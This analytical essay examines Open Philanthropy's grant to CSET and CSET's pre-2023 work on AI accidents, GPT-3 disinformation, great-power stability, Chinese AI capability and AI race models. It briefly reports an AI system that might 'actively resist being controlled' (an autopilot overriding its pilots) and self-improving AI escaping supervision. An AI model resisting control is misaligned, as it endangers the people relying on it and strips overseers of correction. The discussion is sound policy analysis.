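For these reasons, the premise was more of a hope than a forecast in 2019. Open Philanthropy could have given it a firmer basis by agreeing with CSET that the centre would regularly do some work on catastrophic risks, or would start such work if certain developments in AI occurred. It listed neither among its goals for the grant.

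### The cost of waiting

Open Philanthropy may have seen little drawback in CSET saying less about AI risk. If publicity about the risk led to bad regulation and hostile researchers, as Karnofsky feared, then an institution did some good by staying quiet. The reservation that it might be too early for useful advice also supports saying less, since postponing a warning does little harm when nobody knows what officials should do about it. Other grantees were also free to talk about extinction while CSET worked on subjects such as supply chains.

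But those grantees mostly talked to other people. An undersecretary of defence who heard from CSET and not from FHI would learn that AI was brittle, that it mattered for competition with China and that Skynet was a fantasy. All of this was reasonable in 2019, but it could leave the official less prepared for a later warning, because CSET, which he trusted, had encouraged him to think of dangerous AI as science fiction.

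The harm from saying less about catastrophic risk also depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. Karnofsky had put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 10% or more. CSET could spend ten years earning trust and lose almost nothing if transformative AI was many decades away, but if it was near, those years might be most of the time available for writing standards, training inspectors and negotiating with other governments, all of which are slow. Open Philanthropy gave its attention to AI largely because of the early scenarios, so it should have judged CSET's approach mainly by how well it would do in them, and saying less does the most harm in those scenarios.

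CSET could have said somewhat more without much risk to its credibility. Matheny could have kept his joke about Flubber and added a sentence on why later systems might be more dangerous than current ones.

### Was it the framing or the person?

A simpler explanation of the grant is that Open Philanthropy found Matheny, an exceptional person who was available, and he brought the national-security framing with him. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that philanthropists sometimes have to back groups "based largely on their leadership and mission", without immediate plans for impact. Toner named Matheny's availability as one of the reasons CSET existed, and Matheny quoted to Schneider the Washington saying that "personnel is policy". Open Philanthropy's reservation about his leaving would also be odd if it had cared only about the type of institution.

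The timing counts against the part of the argument about framing. Open Philanthropy had paid for Danzig's report well over a year before CSET opened, so it was already trying to reach the national-security community through one of that community's members. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* (2018) lists a related award of more than $5 million to Danzig's think tank for AI policy work. Matheny's leadership was not a factor in that award.

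Matheny could also discuss AI in terms of existential risk, having worked on the subject at Oxford and spoken at effective altruist conferences. In October 2019 he gave a public lecture at Cambridge for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose audience did not need such risks presented as security issues. Yet CSER (2019) announced his subject as CSET's approach to AI and US national security. This fits the idea that he saw security as CSET's real subject at least as well as the idea that he was using it to reach officials.

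Matheny's involvement probably explains why the grant was so large better than it explains why the money went to a security institution. The awards for Danzig's work were small, while Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* lists CSET as Open Philanthropy's largest AI recommendation of the year. Without somebody of Matheny's standing, it might have continued to make modest grants to existing security think tanks.

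His departure in February 2021 partly tested whether Open Philanthropy's funding depended on him. The funder had said it would need to reconsider its support, but six months later it awarded CSET another $38.92 million over three years, or about $13 million a year, compared with $11 million a year under the first grant. The renewal shows that Open Philanthropy wanted a security think tank even after he had gone. It doesn't show whether the funder would have started the centre without him, because by then CSET had a staff and a record of its own. His successor, Dewey Murdick, had also worked at IARPA and had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security.

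## What CSET published on catastrophic and frontier risk before 2023

Before 2023, CSET published a fair amount on how AI systems fail, some work on how people might misuse them or enter a war inadvertently because of them, and very little on AI that could escape human control. Each subject made up a minority of CSET's output, which had reached more than 120 reports by August 2021.

Matheny had set out three streams of research in his launch interview with Georgetown University. One would compare countries' scientific and industrial strength in AI, using figures on investment, publications, data and hardware. Another would study flows of talent and knowledge, including which trade and workforce policies suited a global competition and how to protect information from theft. The third would look at AI's effect on other strategic technologies. It included Matheny's question about avoiding accidents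 and miscalculation, which gave the funder's worries a small place in the plan.

CSET largely kept to this plan. In September and October 2020, it published studies of private investment in AI, American demand for AI workers, the semiconductor workforce, research policy and cooperation with allies. Its subjects were more varied by 2022. That July, it reported on high-school cybersecurity competitions. In August, it mapped high-containment biology laboratories, because an accident at one could harm the public and nobody had a complete list.

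In its three-year review, CSET featured skilled immigration, the AI workforce and semiconductors most prominently, and counted more than 10 analyses of chip supply chains. In his opening letter, Murdick did mention machine learning failures, and he hoped to find partners for work on AI assurance and treaty verification.

### Four levels of engagement

Whether CSET wrote about "AI risk" depends on what the phrase covers. Its publications on danger can be sorted into four levels:

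- Accidents and reliability: why the AI systems of the day fail, and how to make them dependable.
- Misuse of large models: what people could deliberately do with systems such as OpenAI's text generator GPT-3.
- Stability between great powers: how AI could contribute to an arms race or an unintended war.
- General AI: explicit discussion of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, of losing control over it, or of human extinction.

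The list starts with problems that officials already recognised and ends with the one that first drew Open Philanthropy to AI. Each publication appears under its main subject, so a brief on accidents with a single sentence about machines that resist control appears under accidents rather than general AI.

### Accidents and reliability

In 2021 CSET published four short introductions under the title *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, and later added a fifth. In the overview, CSET defined AI safety as technical research into the causes of unintended behaviour in machine learning and into tools that make such behaviour less likely. Engineers can show that a well-designed aircraft is extremely unlikely to fail, but nobody could show the same for a machine-learning system, because it might meet a situation its makers had never considered. CSET divided the problem into robustness (the system stays within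 safe limits in unfamiliar settings), assurance (people can analyse and understand it) and specification (it behaves as its designer intended).

Specification failures are a common, milder form of the problem Karnofsky feared, in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. An official who read the series would have learned the central idea behind his fear, as it applied to the machine learning of 2021.

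*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) used the same three categories to organise 12 invented scenarios, most of them modelled on real incidents. Two involve the same electricity company. In the first, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, and the company's software registers a huge surplus of power and shuts down several plants within seconds. This is a failure of robustness, because bad input caused the error. The company fixes the weakness, but during a heatwave a year later the new version pursues high prices so aggressively that dozens of turbines break. This is a failure of specification, because the data were good and the software followed its instructions, which did not account for wear and tear.

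The scenario closest to Open Philanthropy's concerns is about missile defence. An American system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for incoming missiles and launches interceptors by itself. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, who believe they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. Arnold and Toner based part of the scenario on the Soviet false alarm of 1983. The missile-defence scenario is the only one of the 12 with an obvious route to a global catastrophe. The others include a chemical leak, misdirected ambulances and an airstrike on school buses.

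Arnold and Toner went further in one sentence of the brief, writing that an AI system might "actively resist being controlled", either by design or because it had learned to do so in training. In their example of resistance by design, an autopilot overrides its pilots because engineers gave it a feature that softens sudden movements of the controls, and the aircraft crashes into a hotel. The brief includes no scenario about a system that learned to resist.

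Arnold and Toner, like Matheny, worried more about the flaws of current systems than about the power of later ones. They thought later AI might have fewer accidents, but they did not count on it. They also worried that companies and governments would build the flawed models of 2020 into critical systems and keep them for decades. Airlines and stock exchanges still use COBOL, a programming language from 1960. Better testing would help with more powerful systems too, but a policymaker who had read only *AI Accidents* could reasonably have hoped that progress in AI would reduce the danger.

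Their view of what makes accidents likely was much closer to the funder's. They put competitive pressure first, giving the example of the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in a hurry to compete with an Airbus model. Two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. Their other risk factors included systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene and the use of one model in many places, so that a single flaw causes trouble in all of them at once.

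The brief's recommendations on ordinary accidents could also support policies meant for extreme ones, whether or not Arnold and Toner intended this. They wanted the government to collect reports of accidents and near misses, and perhaps to compel companies to disclose some of them. They also wanted a national testbed at NIST, cooperation with other countries, possibly including China, and more money for safety research, which received almost none of the billions that government and industry spent on AI. Incident reports, safety research and testing all have counterparts among Muehlhauser's 12 policy ideas of 2023.

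Toner and Acharya (2022) continued this line of research at CSET in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, which used data to map scientific work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system tries to infer what people want. Another donor, the Hewlett Foundation, also paid for research on accidents. Its *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* (2019) records a two-year, $2 million grant to CSET for work on AI and cybersecurity, with accident risk in cyber operations as one of four initial topics. Donors could evidently support research on accidents without any special interest in transformative AI.

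### Misuse of large models

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, and CSET's researchers had free access to it while it was still closed to the public. For *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), they tested it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
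| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Good, and more consistent after extra training |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten to fit a chosen view | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Seeding | New narratives for conspiracy theories such as QAnon | A close match in style, with unknown effects on believers |
| Wedging | Messages aimed at dividing particular groups | Credible within minutes when a person helped, but with stereotypes and racist language |
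| Persuasion | Messages that change people's opinions | Changes in survey answers on two international issues |

In the persuasion test, people chose the best of GPT-3's short messages about the withdrawal from Afghanistan and about sanctions on China, and showed them to survey respondents. After respondents read five messages, the share who opposed the sanctions doubled. This result measures the combined effect of GPT-3 and a human editor, who discarded the weaker messages, and survey answers are easier to change than votes.

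Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted the researchers' conclusion that no existing system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran a disinformation campaign during the 2016 US election. But they expected GPT-3 to help such an organisation produce far more messages of moderate to high quality. They regarded their results as a low-end estimate, because a government with more money and fewer scruples could probably do better. They thought China and Russia were capable of building a similar system. Since readers could not easily tell GPT-3's writing from a person's, the researchers recommended targeting the fake accounts that spread the messages rather than trying to work out who had written the text.

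Toner had given a reason to be sceptical of such threats in a podcast interview that CSET summarised. Deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings) took considerable resources, she said, while a propagandist could use Photoshop or hire low-wage workers to post on social media. That argument is weaker for GPT-3, because it can write the posts those workers would be hired to write.

In December 2021, CSET continued its work on automated disinformation by starting a series on it. The first report covered the stages by which human operators build a disinformation campaign.

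*Truth, Lies, and Automation* was research on frontier risk two years before the phrase became common, because it tested one of the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and considered what a better-equipped user could do with a similar one. It was hardly research on catastrophic risk. The researchers worried about political division and deception, which are serious problems but fall far short of the global disasters that Open Philanthropy had in mind.

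### Stability between great powers

CSET came closest to Danzig's argument in one of its earliest briefs, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019). Imbrie and Kania feared that the United States, China and Russia would rush to deploy unsafe or untested military AI to gain an advantage. They thought that political and military leaders were sometimes more enthusiastic about the technology than aware of its risks. One of their examples was Poseidon, a self-navigating, nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia reportedly planned to deploy by 2027. They also warned that AI systems from different countries might interact unpredictably and escalate a conflict that nobody wanted, an emergent effect in Danzig's sense.

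Imbrie and Kania proposed measures to correct misperceptions and make each side's policies and capabilities more visible to the others. They acknowledged that although cooperation on safety could prevent accidents, it could also make a rival's AI more reliable and so help the rival deploy new weapons sooner.

Here, a reader who fears catastrophe and a reader who fears losing to China want different things. Whether to help a rival make a weapon safer depends partly on how the rival would behave. Help reduces the danger of an accident if the rival would deploy an unreliable weapon anyway, but brings deployment forward if the rival would otherwise wait until the weapon worked. Imbrie and Kania left the question of how much different countries care about reliability to later research, and concluded that any cooperation would have to balance the benefits against the drawbacks. They supported selective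 engagement, but did not give a rule for how much American information or advantage to give up for it.

CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* suggested starting by adding AI safety to existing US–China and US–Russia talks on cybersecurity, nuclear issues and strategic stability. Armed forces tend to assume the worst about each other, so a place to ask questions before a crisis would help.

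Many governments and organisations had called for AI arms control, but few had explained how to check that countries were complying. CSET also published a brief that offered a starting point for such checks. In May 2021 it compared four narratives about AI, on the grounds that stories such as the "arms race" shape public opinion as well as reflect it.

CSET put Open Philanthropy's concern about unintended war in national-security terms and kept much of its substance. Imbrie and Kania described dangers that were recognisably the accidents, arms races and emergent effects Open Philanthropy had listed when it explained its first grant.

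### General AI

CSET's most direct discussion of human-level AI in these years was about China. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) set out to identify who in China was working towards "general AI", by which they meant software that can function more autonomously in unfamiliar situations. The project followed *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which covered AI modelled on the brain and devices that connect brains to computers.

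They rejected the more familiar term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, because they thought it encouraged people to look for a machine copy of the human mind. Such a person might overlook a Chinese system that was very capable but did not think like a human. The usual Chinese term puts "general" before "artificial intelligence", which avoids the comparison. Their literature review found at least five possible routes:

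- writing algorithms that imitate intelligent human behaviour
- reverse-engineering the brain
- running algorithms fast enough to repeat the work of evolution
- building some new kind of intelligence that need not resemble ours
- joining human brains to machines

They described about 30 Chinese organisations and proposed a "watchboard" that would use public sources to track and perhaps forecast China's progress.

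Hannas and his colleagues knew the literature on superintelligence and discussed writers including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. They did not rule out AI that exceeds human abilities, but they did not consider it especially likely. They expected the results of advanced AI to be just as "portentous" whatever form it took.

*China's Advanced AI Research* warned in its introduction that China might develop advanced AI first. China's 2017 plan aimed for a "first-mover advantage", and the paper explained that the leader in AI might pull further ahead because AI could produce better versions of itself. People who worry about losing control of AI often start from the same possibility, since a system that keeps improving itself might soon be beyond anybody's supervision. The paper treated it as a reason to worry about America's ability to compete, which was closer to adopting the audience's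 goals than to translating a concern about catastrophe.

A watchboard could still be useful to someone who worried that any advanced laboratory might produce an uncontrollable system, because it would show what the laboratories were doing. But officials could not tell from this information whether to respond with negotiations, safety research or a faster American programme, and an introduction about competition would steer them towards the faster programme.

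### How long computing could drive progress

In January 2022 CSET also tried to forecast where the largest AI models were heading. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) started from a trend that OpenAI researchers had described in 2018, in which the computing power used to train the most demanding models had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012.

Lohn and Musser measured computation in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the number of calculations made in a day by a computer that performs a thousand trillion a second, and it cost about $450 at Google's prices for renting its chips. GPT-3 had needed roughly 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, or $1.65 million on the most favourable assumptions. The trend implied that the largest model at the end of 2021 would need just over a million, at a cost of more than $450 million. Lohn and Musser then projected the trend further into the future.

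| Date on the trend | Cost of the largest training run | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | More than $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | Search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP | |

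US GDP in 2026 would be nearly 60,000 times the cost at the end of 2021, a gap of about 16 doublings. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the cost would close that gap in around four and a half years. Cheaper computing would hardly help, because halving the price offsets only one doubling. Even if prices halved every two years, which was faster than they had recently been falling, the cost would pass GDP by May 2027. The supply of chips was another limit, because by the end of 2025 the trend would require every processor in every data centre to work on one model for three years.

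Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would have to break within two or three years and might already have broken. They expected AI to keep improving, but thought progress would depend more on better algorithms and on models designed for particular uses. They therefore advised the government to invest in talent, including skilled immigrants, rather than simply outspend rivals on computing. They suspected that GPT-4 was taking so long because OpenAI had turned from building bigger models to adapting GPT-3 for commercial products.

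The arithmetic was right, and the trend did break. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But this was still roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and companies did not lose interest in scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes rapid growth in model capabilities and puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. Training costs grew more slowly than the old trend implied, but fast enough to keep producing much more capable systems. CSET remained doubtful for some time, judging in its later *Summary of Scaling AI* that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing.

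*AI and Compute* does not fit any of the four levels, because danger was not its main subject. Lohn and Musser noted that leaving the largest models to a few trusted organisations might make misuse harder. They were more concerned that a small group of rich companies would shut other researchers out, and wanted vetted researchers to have access. So CSET was following the most advanced AI quite closely a year before 2023, but it focused mainly on cost, talent and competition.

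### The turn to frontier AI

In late 2023 CSET wrote about regulating frontier models, a subject much closer to the one that had led Open Philanthropy to fund it. By then Muehlhauser had published his 12 ideas and the Center for AI Safety had issued its statement on extinction, so CSET took up the larger risks only after others had made them a public issue. The case for funding a trusted security institution was based on the expectation that it would raise those risks when they became pressing.

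CSET's interest in frontier risk then grew. In July 2025 it held a workshop on AI that automates AI research, and on whether this could lead to an "intelligence explosion" of very rapid progress, and it was planning a paper on the subject. Hannas and his colleagues had mentioned self-improving AI in 2022, but as something that might benefit China. CSET appointed Toner interim executive director from 2 September 2025, and she told ChinaTalk that the centre was hiring someone to work on frontier AI.

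Toner thought AGI or superintelligence might come soon enough to matter for policy, but she said the new research would not amount to "CSET predicts AGI in 2027". Her best guess was that AI would stay "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. Progress would then be slower, giving governments time to set up commissions and debate their reports. She preferred the term "frontier AI" to AGI, which she called "messy and contested", much as Hannas and his colleagues had done.

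### Why CSET wrote so little about it earlier

When Schneider remarked that CSET had written about export controls in 2020 but had never published an "AI will arrive in 2027" analysis, Toner agreed that it had done a lot of work on scaling and on testing models for weaknesses, but not what she called the "OMG AGI" work. CSET might have kept quiet for strategic reasons, its staff might not have shared the concern, or there might have been too little to write about at that stage of the technology.

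If CSET had a deliberate strategy, it would have been to earn officials' trust with respectable subjects and leave the alarming one, catastrophic risk, for later. Toner's remark in 2019 that she did not consider human-like AI in her day job is consistent with this. So is *AI Accidents*, in which she and Arnold raised the possibility of AI that learns to resist control and then gave a tamer example. They almost certainly knew the larger argument about catastrophic risk, since they took their three categories from DeepMind's safety team and Toner had come from Open Philanthropy.

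But a mild example in a paper doesn't show whether its authors were being tactful or thought the mild case was more likely. Neither Toner nor Matheny has described a plan to delay raising the subject. CSET also included the word "superintelligence" in a 2022 report, though the report was about China, which was the safest way to bring up the subject in Washington.

CSET could not blame its funder or its clients for the gap. Open Philanthropy had given it plenty of latitude, and the centre was proud of having studied semiconductors before most of Washington saw their strategic importance. It could have tried to draw its clients' attention to advanced AI in the same way.

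Toner gave more direct evidence about the staff in 2025, when she told ChinaTalk that she came from the AI safety community but that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. She was describing her team in 2025, but few people became less interested in AGI between 2019 and 2025, so the earlier team was probably no more convinced. Publications from 2022 also suggest this. Hannas and his colleagues did not think superintelligence was especially likely, and Lohn and Musser expected the main driver of AI progress to slow down. Researchers with these views had no reason to write about an approaching catastrophe, with or without a strategy.

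This explanation leaves open why CSET had so few people with other opinions. Its founders mostly hired experts on security, China, law and data. They may have wanted colleagues whom officials would trust, in which case strategy had some influence through hiring rather than through any instruction to keep quiet. They may also have hired the best people they could find for the research streams that Matheny announced.

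Toner's own explanation is mainly about the technology. She told ChinaTalk that the "giant gulf" between the systems researchers could test and hypothetical worries about AGI had narrowed over the previous two years, so CSET could now study existing systems and extrapolate from them. In 2019 she had given Wiblin and Harris a rule of thumb for talking sensibly about AI, which was to replace "AI" with "advanced statistics" and see whether the sentence still made sense. The rule was good at showing what was wrong with the idea of keeping AI inside American borders, but it would also have made any warning about AI escaping human control sound ridiculous.

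CSET's response to GPT-3 is the best evidence for her account. Once CSET had a powerful general system to test, it produced a substantial study of misuse within about a year. It also turned to frontier regulation after models had improved a great deal.

Still, a lack of systems to test explains a lack of experiments better than it explains a lack of argument. CSET also published work on things it could not measure. Arnold and Toner described a hypothetical taxi that braked for a picture of Bruce Springsteen on a bus, and Lohn and Musser extended a trend to a training run that would cost more than the American economy produces in a year. CSET could have used either method in a short brief on what might go wrong if AI became much more capable than anyone in Washington expected. Karnofsky had written about that possibility in 2016, when the technology provided even less evidence.

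The technology and the staff's opinions explain most of the gap. Researchers who want evidence and doubt that a danger is close will wait until they can test something. Strategy may also have contributed, especially to the choice of staff and examples, but this is an inference. The difference matters to Open Philanthropy because an institution that is withholding a warning can decide to give it early, but one that is unconvinced will wait for the evidence.

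## Research on Chinese AI capabilities and how it was heard

Before 2023, CSET published much more about China's progress in AI than about the possibility of AI escaping human control. Open Philanthropy thought officials worried too much about staying ahead of other countries. Accurate research on China might have calmed officials if it showed a weaker rival than they feared, or alarmed them if it showed a stronger one. Institutions funded by Open Philanthropy produced both kinds of research.

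### Lower estimates of Chinese strength

Jeffrey Ding led research on China at the Governance of AI programme of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His March 2018 report for the programme, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018), compares China's AI strategy with its earlier plans for science and technology. It also considers what drives progress in AI, such as hardware, data and talented scientists, and presents an index for measuring any country's potential in AI. Ding thanked Muehlhauser and Toner for their comments, so both knew this research before CSET opened.

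By the following year Ding was arguing in public that people exaggerated China's AI capabilities. Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, presented him in Fortune as a counterpoint to talk of an arms race. Ding cited an unpublished dissertation by Jon Schmid, who had counted military patents that mentioned autonomous or unmanned systems and found that the United States accumulated seven times as many as China between 2003 and 2015. Ding accepted that patents were an imperfect guide, since armed forces do not patent many of their most important systems.

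In December 2019, CSET published its own estimate of China's public spending on AI research, which was much lower than other figures then in circulation. South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* quotes a speaker at a US Air Force event who mentioned $12 billion and expected at least $70 billion by 2020. CSET's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold 2019) started from the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018 and estimated how much of each kind of research concerned AI.

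| Chinese government research, 2018 | Total | Estimated AI share | Estimated AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $90–290 million |
| Applied research and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Military research | Up to $27 billion | 1–10% | Up to $2.7 billion |

For basic research, Acharya and Arnold searched a database of grants from China's main science foundation and found 1,268 that mentioned AI, worth 3.1% of the money. For applied research, they read calls for proposals from one group of national programmes, which described 594 projects. Between 22 and 85 of these concerned AI, depending on how strict the reading was. Their military estimate is much closer to guesswork. They calculated it by assuming that the $44.8 billion of science spending the finance ministry had left unexplained was all military, which they thought highly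 unlikely, and that 60% of it went on research.

They concluded with "low to moderate confidence" that China had spent a few billion dollars, about as much as the US government planned to spend in 2020. They were more confident that it had not spent tens of billions. Even the highest figures in the table's last column add up to only about $8.4 billion, and reaching $20 billion would have taken more than a fifth of all the research money in the table.

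The debate changed in 2023, when ChatGPT alarmed Congress. That June, Ding, Toner and Jenny Xiao argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and that fear of China was therefore a poor reason to leave AI unregulated. Their scepticism about China's capabilities directly supported regulation, a policy that someone worried about an AI catastrophe might want.

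### Higher estimates of Chinese strength

Other CSET research gave officials more to worry about. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019), one of the centre's first papers, examined technology transfer, which is harder to express as a single number than spending. Technology transfer also complicates the lower estimates, because a country that can obtain technology abroad may be stronger than its research budget suggests.

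*China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, August 2021) used enrolment figures to project that by 2025 Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and American ones about 40,000. The number of students starting such degrees in China had risen from 59,670 in 2016 to 83,134 in 2019. These totals cover all these fields, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular, and they don't show where graduates go to work. Many people who earn American doctorates come from abroad, and some Chinese graduates emigrate.

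Two months later, CSET published its most detailed evidence about the Chinese armed forces in *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy 2021). The researchers collected 66,207 purchasing notices that military units and state-owned defence companies had issued in 2020, of which 18,354 were public contracts for equipment. They searched the contract names for words such as "intelligent" and "unmanned" and removed irrelevant results, such as contracts in which "learning" referred to military education. This left 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the 18,354. The Chinese military spends about $86 billion a year on equipment, and 1.9% of that is roughly $1.6 billion.

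Fedasiuk and colleagues extrapolated their $1.6 billion estimate from small contracts. Only 205 of the 343 notices gave a price, and these averaged $240,000, for a total of about $49 million. The estimate assumes that AI's share of the money equals its share of the contracts, although the contracts as a whole covered everything from toilet seats to combat drones. They regarded $1.6 billion as a minimum because the most expensive AI projects were probably secret.

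For the top of their range, they used Acharya and Arnold's upper limit of $2.7 billion for military research, and repeated the warning that the true figure might be much less. But this figure measured research in 2018, not purchases in 2020, and Acharya and Arnold had asked readers not to cite the components of their estimate on their own. Their estimate was also part of an argument that China was spending less than people thought, while the study that reused the figure was more worrying.

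Fedasiuk and his colleagues judged that China's military was probably spending about as much on AI as America's. They cited estimates that the Pentagon had spent between $800 million and $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. If only the AI spending counts, China was spending about twice as much as the United States. But 35% of the Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, so it seems fairer to include both ranges. That brings the American total to between $2.5 billion and $4.8 billion, which is probably more than China was spending.

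### Why knowing more can be dangerous

It seems obvious that governments will make better decisions if they know the truth about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave a mathematical reason to doubt this. They imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system, each of which could go faster by taking fewer precautions. Three quantities matter in their model:

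- Capability (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Safety (*s*) is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- Enmity (*e*) is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 if it does not care who wins to 1 if it would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

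The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

In this example, two teams are bitter enemies, so *e* = 1, and *µ* = 2. In the first case, neither team knows how capable either team is. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, or *ε*/2. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, which is at most 1, so the team gains at most *ε*/2. But the team already had an even chance of winning, and if it wins, the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, an expected loss of *ε*/2. Cutting safety therefore brings no net gain, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

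If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the best choice for both is to set safety at half their capability. A weak team takes more risks because it will seldom win, and so will seldom face the consequences. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, and if it wins, there is a 25% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is one in three.

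Finally, suppose both teams know both capabilities, which are 1.5 and 1.2. If the stronger team chose complete safety, the weaker one could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below 0.7. To make overtaking not worthwhile, the stronger team has to reduce its safety to 0.3, the gap between the two capabilities. The weaker team could then draw level only by abandoning safety altogether, which would guarantee a disaster. So the stronger team wins with a 70% chance of disaster, compared with 25% when it knew only its own capability.

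Knowing both teams' capabilities can also reduce risk. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6, the stronger team can choose complete safety because it knows its lead is large enough. If it knew only its own capability, it would accept a 10% risk. But with these values of *e* and *µ*, the added risk in close contests outweighs the reduction in uneven ones, and the average risk rises to 5/12, or about 42%.

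The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a different order when the teams are less hostile and gain more by cutting corners:

| What each team knows | Risk if *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 | Risk if *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns, but in the second it is better for the teams to know about each other than for each to know only about itself.

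A think tank that studies a rival cannot know in advance whether it will find a close contest or a wide gap, so it cannot assume that its research will be safe. This objection applies less well to 2019, because the model compares ignorance with accurate knowledge, whereas many people in Washington wrongly believed that China was closer than it was. Suppose the stronger team thinks the gap is 0.3 when it is really 1.2. By the same rule, it will accept a 70% chance of disaster when it could have had complete safety, and a study that corrected its mistake would remove the danger. This is the best case for Ding's work and for CSET's spending estimate.

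### Models in which rivals can respond

Armstrong and his colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once. *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) let competitors choose repeatedly whether to follow safety procedures, which are costly and slow them down. The later model includes a chance that the unsafe competitor is caught. Suppose a market is worth 100 and the unsafe competitor moves three times as fast as the safe one. The safe competitor receives 25 if its rival goes undetected and 100 if its rival is caught. If the chance of detection is 50%, the safe competitor can expect 62.5, less the cost of its precautions.

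A rival's spending shows how strong it is, while an inspection shows whether it is being careful. CSET's estimates of contracts and doctorates addressed the rival's strength, and its brief on checking compliance with arms control was about whether the rival was being careful.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that openness about capabilities can help too. It models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. Suppose safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, and their profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced. Keeping pace with safety research would reduce that growth to 5%, so the companies would do better to hold back together if racing carried a constant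 risk of disaster above 5% a year.

Each company might still race for fear that the other would. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint was harder to maintain when companies could hide new capabilities until they deployed them. If one company secretly raced for six months while its rival advanced only as fast as safety research, it would gain a lead equal to three months' work at top speed before the rival could react. They wrote about companies, but thought their results might also apply to the United States and China.

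Secrecy helps in Armstrong's model because teams can use information only to decide how much risk to take in a single contest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy hurts because companies can slow down as long as they see their rival doing the same. None of the later work removes the basic incentive to cut corners to finish first, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats as a familiar mechanism.

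*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing exactly when the game would end. People who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. If governments react in the same way, telling one that it is losing is riskier than telling it that it is winning. But a few rounds of a game are only weak evidence about governments, which have armies, budgets and many people who have to agree.

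### The hearing in June 2019

The record of one hearing better shows how officials responded to this kind of research. On 7 June 2019 Ding, Toner and Elsa Kania testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Kania worked at CNAS and was also a research fellow at CSET. The commission's transcript, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), begins with a statement by Commissioner Thea Lee, who had concluded before hearing any of the witnesses that China's efforts to gain a decisive advantage "present a significant threat".

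Toner told the commissioners that China was clearly paying attention to AI, but that indicators suggested it had "not yet had significant success". She was concerned that China might use American technology against the United States, but thought the openness of AI research also had advantages. Google and Facebook had made TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most widely used software platforms for building AI, and researchers everywhere depended on them, which strengthened the United States. She recommended more money for basic research and called American immigration policy a "self-inflicted wound".

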